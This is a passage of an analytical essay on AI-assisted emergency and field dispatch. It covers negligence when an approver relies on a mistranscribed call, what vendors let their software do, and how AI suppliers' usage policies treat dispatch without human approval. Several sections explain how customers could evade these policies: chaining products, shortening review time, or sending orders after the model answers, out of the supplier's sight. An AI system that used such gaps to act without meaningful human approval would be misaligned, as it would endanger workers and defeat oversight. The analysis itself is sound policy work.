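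Morgan Lewis advises companies to document safety decisions as human decisions that AI informed but didn't control. This is sound advice when the description is accurate. But if a dispatcher had four seconds and only the software's summary, she hardly made the decision. A company that follows the advice and records the decision as hers creates a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

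### One death, four links

In the earlier example, a woman's husband has stopped breathing after a fight with a neighbour. Suppose she says of the neighbour, "He's got a knife", and the software transcribes this as "He's got a wife". It proposes sending two paramedics straight in. The dispatcher approves after four seconds. The neighbour is still in the flat, and he kills one of the paramedics.

Investigators then learn that the vendor had replaced its speech model nine days earlier and the agency hadn't repeated its tests. In the spring, the agency had also made the software's weapon alerts less sensitive because staff complained about false alarms. The dispatcher was covering two desks for a sick colleague, and her shift supervisor had just told everyone to clear the queue by midnight.

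A negligence claim generally has to show that someone owed the paramedic a duty of care, breached it, and thereby contributed to his death. What has to be proved differs for each link in the chain.

| Link | What someone must prove | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software had a defect or a known weakness, the vendor failed to fix it or warn of it, and the weakness affected this order | Model version in use, history of changes, test results on noisy calls, warnings to customers, earlier complaints |
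| Agency | It knew or should have found out that the software was unreliable, or configured it carelessly | Local tests, alert settings and the reasons for them, near-miss reports, rates of refusal, staffing decisions |
| Approver | She had the time, information and authority to stop the order, and a competent dispatcher would have done so | Audio of the call, the screen as she saw it, times of the proposal and approval, her other open incidents, her training |
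| Supervisor | He knew or should have known that she couldn't check properly, and he could have done something about it | Roster, messages during the shift, length of the queue, requests for more staff and the replies |

The dispatcher will probably face the first questions, since her name is on the order and a four-second review looks careless. Her responsibility depends on whether she could have discovered the knife. She bears some if her screen had a button that played the caller's last ten seconds and she had ten seconds to spare. If she had only the transcript, she could not have learned about the knife by studying it longer.

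Investigators can test whether a dispatcher was negligent in approving a proposal by giving it to twenty other dispatchers, mixed in with routine proposals, under the same workload and without telling them what happened. If seventeen approve it, she did what most of her colleagues would have done, and it is hard to call her negligent. Investigators need a saved copy of her screen to run this test. If the log records only "approved, 23:41:07", the agency can blame her for the approval and she has no evidence to defend herself with.

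The supervisor's responsibility depends on his messages. An instruction to clear the queue isn't negligent in itself, because callers were waiting. It becomes harder to defend if he knew that she was alone on two desks. If he asked for a replacement that evening and a manager refused, the manager's reply is the most important record.

Causation is the difficult part of the case against the agency. Failing to repeat the tests is a lapse, but the family must also show that a test would have revealed the problem. They could run 100 old recordings that mention a knife through both versions of the speech model. If the old version misses the word in 3 recordings and the new one misses it in 15, an hour of testing would probably have exposed the fault. If both miss it in 3, the agency's lapse may have made no difference. The family would need to check the change to the alerts in the same way, because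 even the most sensitive setting might not have triggered an alert with the word "wife" in the transcript.

The vendor's records are usually the hardest to get. Its own tests may show that it knew the new model did badly with frightened callers, but the agency may never have seen them, and the contract may make the agency responsible for checking transcripts. Even the logs may be on the vendor's servers. Article 26, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control. An agency that wants to be able to explain a death should therefore secure access to the rest before it signs the contract.

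If the software had sent the paramedics without approval, the dispatcher's row would disappear from the table and the other three would remain. Whether the family would have lost anything depends on the answers in her row. Automatic dispatch would have removed only a scapegoat if she couldn't have heard the word "knife", but otherwise it would have removed the person best placed to save the paramedic and to answer for his death.

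All of these inquiries depend on records that can vanish quickly. Morgan Lewis warns that automated systems may keep overwriting data after an accident unless someone intervenes, and that lawyers for the injured may then accuse the company of destroying evidence. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is too short for software that sends people into danger, because an inquest or a lawsuit can easily begin later. The agency should save the audio, the screen, the settings and the model version on the night of the death, and ask the vendor to do the same before it installs the next update.

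## Where vendors draw the line, and why

A vendor can avoid some of these questions by leaving the order to the customer's staff, and many vendors say they do. Their refusals take four forms:

- a public statement of principle;
- a product that lacks the function;
- a contract that forbids customers to use the product that way;
- a finished system that the vendor declines to release.

Zacuto writes in *Human-Centered AI* that Carbyne, which sells software for handling emergency calls, doesn't believe AI should "make autonomous emergency decisions". This is a statement of principle, which a company can easily make and later abandon.

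Leaving a function out of the product restricts customers more, because anyone who wants it has to get it somewhere else. OnCrew sells an AI answering service to plumbers, electricians and other contractors. Its founder, Abe, explains in *Building contractor automation without overpromising dispatch* that the software takes the call and judges how urgent it is, but a human dispatcher decides whether to send anyone.

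A vendor's contract can prohibit uses that its software may be capable of. The terms of service for Google's cloud products, for example, bar customers from using them for "High-Risk Activities" (Google, 2025).

OroraTech's AI agent for firefighting is the closest example of a system that a vendor has held back. Head reports that it can describe the current state of a fire and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. But the agent is a prototype, and most companies hold back prototypes. Withholding a finished product that customers want to buy would cost a company much more.

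These examples show what vendors say, build, permit and release, but not whether a vendor would turn down a fire service that offered to pay for automatic dispatch.

### What emergency vendors leave to people

Carbyne's AI already does some work alone. It answers calls to a control room's non-emergency lines and transfers callers who need a person. During surges, another tool sorts emergency calls to pick out repeat reports from bystanders, much as the New Orleans tool does. Zacuto also writes that full automation may suit certain contexts best, while "other emergency contexts" may need AI in a supporting role. The word "other" suggests that some emergency work could be fully automated.

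Identifying repeat calls also comes close to making an emergency decision, because a new crash mistaken for one already reported may get no crew. Carbyne does let staff independently check some of its output by playing the original recording alongside the AI's transcript or translation.

In Motorola Solutions' *A New Level of Public Safety*, a company vice president writes that assistive AI "does not execute commands independently". He also praises workflows that automatically run a fixed sequence of steps. The two positions are consistent if a fixed rule doesn't count as AI, but together they would allow a fixed rule to send out a crew without anyone's approval.

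AI can still influence which rule applies. Motorola Solutions' *Mission-critical. AI-powered* lists tools that collect the caller's details, the location and the type of call, and enter them in the dispatch system. A wrong entry can lead to the wrong crew being sent, even though the AI didn't give the order. The company says its prompts require human verification, but this is a weak safeguard unless the dispatcher compares the entry with what the caller said instead of just confirming a form that is already filled in.

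Motorola Solutions also suggests a different division of work, in which AI serves as a second opinion to catch human errors caused by tiredness, inexperience or bias. The person would decide first, and the software would flag anything that looked wrong. At the chlorine plant, the supervisor might order the two workers in, and the software might then show a warning that the badge reader had recorded no exits since midnight. This arrangement lets the supervisor keep practising these decisions, although he might ignore a correct warning, as some dispatchers in Copenhagen did.

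Knogin's *AI-Powered Deflection & Intelligent Dispatch* (2026) describes a product that goes further than Carbyne's because its AI agent handles routine emergency calls as well as non-emergency ones. Administrators set the thresholds that determine which calls the agent takes, and can change them for different shifts. Dispatchers see every such call on a board with a live transcript and can take over any of them with one action, which gives them a veto over the agent's call answering. The agent passes calls that need a response to human dispatchers.

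A call may sound routine until the caller mentions the one fact that matters. A dispatcher watching eight AI conversations would have to notice a single whispered word, like the one missed in Lowell, in one of the transcripts, and it would appear there only if the software had transcribed it correctly. The agent can also pass a call to a person, but only if it detects that the call needs one.

The table shows how far each company's description of its AI goes.

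| Vendor | Answers callers without a person | Sorts or ranks | Recommends a response | Sends a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbyne | On non-emergency lines | Picks out repeat reports during surges | Not described | Rejects autonomous emergency decisions |
| Motorola Solutions | Not described; it transcribes and translates | Fills in call details for the dispatcher | Not described | AI doesn't act independently, but fixed rules may |
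| Knogin | Routine emergency and non-emergency calls | Separates routine calls from those needing a person | Not described | Human dispatchers do |
| OroraTech | Doesn't take calls | Detects fires from satellites | Predicts how a fire will spread | Not described; its more independent agent is unreleased |

The vendors disagree mainly about answering calls. Zacuto cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI assistants will answer and dispatch 15% of emergency calls in American control rooms by 2028. These products keep answering and dispatching separate, so software could answer 15% of calls by then without dispatching any crews.

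### Whether the AI suppliers' terms cover a storm repair

An agency or company can also build its own dispatcher on a general AI model. The model's supplier sets the limits through a *usage policy*, its rules on what customers may do with the product. Suppose a power company builds an AI agent this way. At 11 p.m. a storm brings down a line on a hill road, and the agent picks two line workers and sends the order to their phones without anyone approving it.

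OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, changed "decisions" to "actions", including any step that materially affects a person's safety. Under the old wording, the power company could have argued that a manager had made the decision months earlier by writing "send the nearest qualified crew", and that the agent only carried it out. The new wording makes sending the order an action that itself needs review.

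OpenAI doesn't say when the review must happen, though the natural reading is that someone reviews the order before it goes out. A company could still claim that an order was reviewed because a supervisor had thirty seconds to cancel it, or even because a manager read it the next morning. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers its ChatGPT agent, is looser still, forbidding automated decisions in such areas without "human involvement".

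Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more exact about review. According to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the version that took effect on 12 November 2026 requires a qualified person to meaningfully review a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. This is human approval in nearly the strict sense, and it excludes an approver who clicks without reviewing.

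But the requirement applies only to a list of areas, which includes setting or changing workers' shifts and hours, but not sending people into danger. If the agent kept the two line workers on after midnight, a person might have to review the longer shift but not the trip up the hill road.

Anthropic has a separate rule for hardware that acts on the model's output without human approval, such as vehicles, drones and high-voltage equipment. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection. So if the agent sent a drone to inspect the fallen line, someone would have to be able to stop it, but the rule wouldn't apply if the agent sent two people. The reasoning may be that people, unlike drones, can stop themselves, but that is true only if they know about the danger and can refuse.

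Anthropic's usage policy has become broader. An earlier version, explained in *Usage policy update*, applied the requirements for high-risk uses only to consumer-facing products and exempted dealings between businesses. The current version has no such limit.

Microsoft and Amazon use vaguer language that covers more. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers, dated April 2025, forbids decisions or actions "without appropriate human oversight" where an application may cause physical harm. This clearly covers the storm order. The code also requires that people be able to monitor systems that act with little or no human intervention, and intervene when appropriate. Microsoft therefore accepts that some systems will act before a person approves, and a human veto would probably be enough to comply.

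Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), requires customers to assess the risks of consequential decisions, including those that affect safety, and to have appropriate human oversight and testing. Its rule on weapons is firmer, forbidding customers to use its AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control". Amazon could have written a similar rule for orders that may kill a customer's own workers, but it lets customers choose the form of oversight.

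Google's cloud terms instead ban high-risk activities outright, with no exception for customers who have a person approve each order. The ban's scope depends on how Google defines the term. ConductAtlas reproduces a definition from the terms of Google's mapping service, which covers activities where using the service, or its failure, could lead to death or injury, and lists "emergency response services" first. If the cloud definition is similar, the power company couldn't even use Google's service to propose a crew for a dispatcher to approve. Such a broad clause is probably meant more to protect Google from lawsuits than to settle who should give the order.

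ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026. A model wrote that summary and, according to the site, no person read it, so customers should check the terms directly. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It forbids automated decisions that harm "individual rights" without human supervision, in fields such as employment and healthcare, and doesn't mention physical safety.

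| Supplier | Do its terms cover the storm order? | Would a human veto be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, as an action that affects safety | Unclear, since the review has no stated time |
| Anthropic | Mostly not, unless the order changes the crew's hours | Only for hardware; listed recommendations need prior review |
| Microsoft | Yes, because physical harm may result | Probably |
| AWS | Yes, as a decision that affects safety | Probably, if the customer can defend it as appropriate |
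| Google | Probably, if the cloud definition resembles the mapping one | No, and neither would human approval |

Anthropic's list of uses that require human review includes setting triage priority in healthcare, so if its model ranked ambulance calls, a qualified person would probably have to review the ranking before a crew went. There is an exception for certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and an ambulance service might argue that sending help at once qualifies. That may wholly favour the patient, but it could also send a paramedic into a room with an armed man, and the exception depends only on the interests of the person the recommendation is about.

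Anthropic also exempts cases where the model applies a fixed rule and makes no judgement about the individual. A service that always sends the nearest ambulance to a cardiac arrest might qualify, if something other than the model identified the arrest.

Police control rooms face stricter terms. OpenAI requires anyone using its services for law enforcement to get its approval first. Anthropic forbids using its models to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, such as whom to investigate or arrest, but it is unclear whether that includes sending an officer to a shooting. The examples suggest that these rules are meant to protect the public from the police, and that any protection they give officers is incidental.

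### Vendors to factories and contractors

The evidence on industrial products is thinner. Protex AI's software analyses workplace video and flags risky events. In *Our Commitment to Responsible AI* (2025), the company promises that people remain "accountable for the final decisions and outcomes", and that safety managers and site supervisors can override or adjust the AI's recommendations. As described, the software gives people information and recommendations but doesn't send them anywhere.

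OnCrew's limit is more concrete because the company built it into the code. When a customer's pipe bursts at 2 a.m., the language model drafts a reply such as "We'll have someone there by three". Before the caller hears it, a separate filter checks for promises, arrival times, prices and diagnoses. It finds "by three" and replaces the sentence with one saying the on-call team will get the details. The system logs the draft, the rule it broke and the final reply, so staff can see where the model tends to break the rules. It then connects the caller to the person on call or, if nobody answers live calls, sends that person an alert.

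The filter also blocks most safety instructions, such as telling a caller to turn off a circuit breaker, but allows explicit life-safety directions, such as telling a caller who smells gas to leave the building. OnCrew therefore lets its AI tell people to get out of danger but not promise that a technician will come. This is close to the distinction between a siren and an order to open the storage room door.

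Neither company's statement settles whether software may, on its own, approve a permit to work or send a technician to a job. A buyer of permit software should ask whether it can mark a permit as approved when no named person has acted. A buyer of scheduling software should ask whether a proposed job can become an order when a timer runs out. For alarms that protect people working alone, the buyer should ask what happens when a worker stops responding. The alarm might only alert a supervisor, or it might send the nearest colleague into the bad air that overcame the worker.

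### Why vendors decline

The reason with the most convincing evidence is that vendors want to keep their customers' trust. Thomas Grübler of OroraTech told Head that if a tool doesn't work, firefighters "will never touch it for the next five or 10 years". Abe warns that a company builds up a "credibility debt" if it advertises dispatch when its product only takes the details and alerts someone. Both men admit that their caution is also good business, which is easy to believe because they could have presented it as pure principle.

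Another reason is that AI's reliability is unproven, which fits the evidence about information that software lacks. Abe says that choosing a technician depends on where everyone is, what they have already promised to do, which parts are on each van and what skills the job needs. He thinks an AI agent could model this, but too slowly and unreliably. Motorola Solutions similarly argues that AI is worse than people at working out what is relevant to a situation.

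Liability is harder to assess because companies rarely discuss it openly. Abe does, but he is worried about missed appointments. If the AI promises a technician at 2:15 and nobody comes, the contractor, not the AI vendor, has to answer to the customer. He doesn't mention the technician's safety. A vendor to fire services has more to fear from a lawsuit, and a human approver gives it somebody else to blame. AWS shifts responsibility through its contract, which makes customers responsible for all decisions, actions and "failures to take action" that result from using its AI.

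Regulation explains the wording of some policies better than it explains why vendors refuse automatic dispatch. Microsoft says it designed its code to fit new rules such as the EU AI Act, but the Act doesn't require vendors to refuse automatic dispatch as long as staff can oversee and override it.

None of these companies makes the ethical arguments for human approval, that someone must be able to answer to a firefighter's widow and that an order should come from someone who understands it. Protex AI does call responsible AI a core value, and there is no reason to doubt that people at these companies care what happens to crews. Carbyne promises officers a fuller picture before they arrive, which would make them safer, but it presents this as a benefit of its AI, not as a reason to keep a person in charge.

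Vendors' reasons for requiring human approval predict what they will do when the software improves. A company that thinks software should never order someone into danger will keep the requirement, while one worried about reliability or trust will relax it. Abe calls dispatch a bad candidate for automation "today", and Zacuto favours adopting automation in steps. Vendors therefore act as if a person must approve every order, but most of their stated reasons support letting software send people once it does better.

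### How firm the lines are

In practice, the customer usually decides what "appropriate" oversight means. Suppose the power company's agent gives 600 orders during a ten-hour storm, and one supervisor can cancel any of them. She has one minute per order if she does nothing else. If the agent gives twice as many orders in the same time, she has thirty seconds. The company could call its oversight appropriate in both cases, and neither Microsoft nor AWS sets a numerical standard that would prove it wrong. Anthropic's requirement of meaningful review by a qualified person gives critics more grounds to object, but it also doesn't specify a minimum review time or the share of errors the reviewer must catch.

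Customers may also be able to weaken human control through settings. Knogin lets administrators choose which calls its AI agent handles. It keeps those settings off the live screen so that a tired dispatcher can't change them mid-shift, but this doesn't stop a manager under pressure to cut costs. A filter written in code, like OnCrew's, is harder to bypass if only the vendor can change it.

Even so, a customer can combine products into a system that dispatches people automatically, even if none of the products does so alone. OnCrew can send its alert straight into a contractor's dispatch software. That software might have a rule that assigns every urgent job to the nearest free technician and sends the order. If a caller reports a smell of gas and OnCrew's AI marks the job as urgent, the rule sends a technician without anyone approving the order. The AI vendor can still truthfully say that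 its product never dispatches anyone, and the maker of the dispatch software that its product only follows the customer's rules.

Enforcement is difficult for a similar reason. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, and Anthropic also monitors use. These methods can catch someone asking how to build a bomb. But the question "Which crew is nearest to 14 Mill Road?" looks the same whether a dispatcher reads the answer or a program sends it straight to the crew. The forbidden step, sending the crew without human approval, happens on the customer's computers after the model has answered. AWS's power to require customers to explain how they intend to use its AI and how they comply with its policy is more useful here.

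Google can suspend a customer at once for breaking its ban on high-risk activities, and Microsoft can withdraw access at its sole discretion. But cutting off a fire service's dispatch software during a storm could kill the people the rule was meant to protect. A sensible supplier would therefore give the service time to switch to another system, and it should ask about human control before the software goes live.

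Suppliers also grant exceptions. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and many fire services are part of government. An emergency service with good test results would be a strong candidate for an exception. Allowing exceptions is reasonable, since a fixed ban could forbid automatic dispatch where it saves lives, but it also makes the published terms negotiable.

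If a vendor refuses, the customer can look for another. Knogin offers to let AI handle routine emergency calls, while Carbyne doesn't. Ambulance services such as SECAmb and CONFIRE already use software that sends crews automatically, so at least one supplier exists for that too. One vendor's refusal may therefore delay a purchase or raise the customer's costs without preventing it. A refusal has more effect if the remaining suppliers are clearly worse, or if a regulator or insurer asks why the careful ones declined.

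### Whether "human in the loop" is marketing

Green's criticism that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools also applies to vendors' promises. The phrase "human in the loop" is easy to use, and it appears on sales pages alongside promises of speed. Motorola Solutions offers to "Automate the routine" and, in the next sentence, describes a human-in-the-loop approach. Carbyne's statement of principle comes from its director of product marketing. None of these vendors publishes how many wrong outputs its customers' staff catch, which would show whether the human makes a difference.

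This criticism is fair for general statements, but less so for limits that a customer can test. OnCrew publishes a telephone number and invites people to try to make its AI promise an arrival time. The AI might make one, since a filter that looks for certain phrases can miss a promise in unusual words, but then the caller would know that the company's claim was false. Public promises can also bind a vendor more than it intended, because an agency can copy them into the contract, and after a death a lawyer can compare them with what the software did.

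An agency can run a similar test on any dispatch product before buying it. It can feed the software a simulated gas leak and wait without approving the proposed order. If the order goes out anyway, the product doesn't require human approval, even if the vendor advertises that it does.
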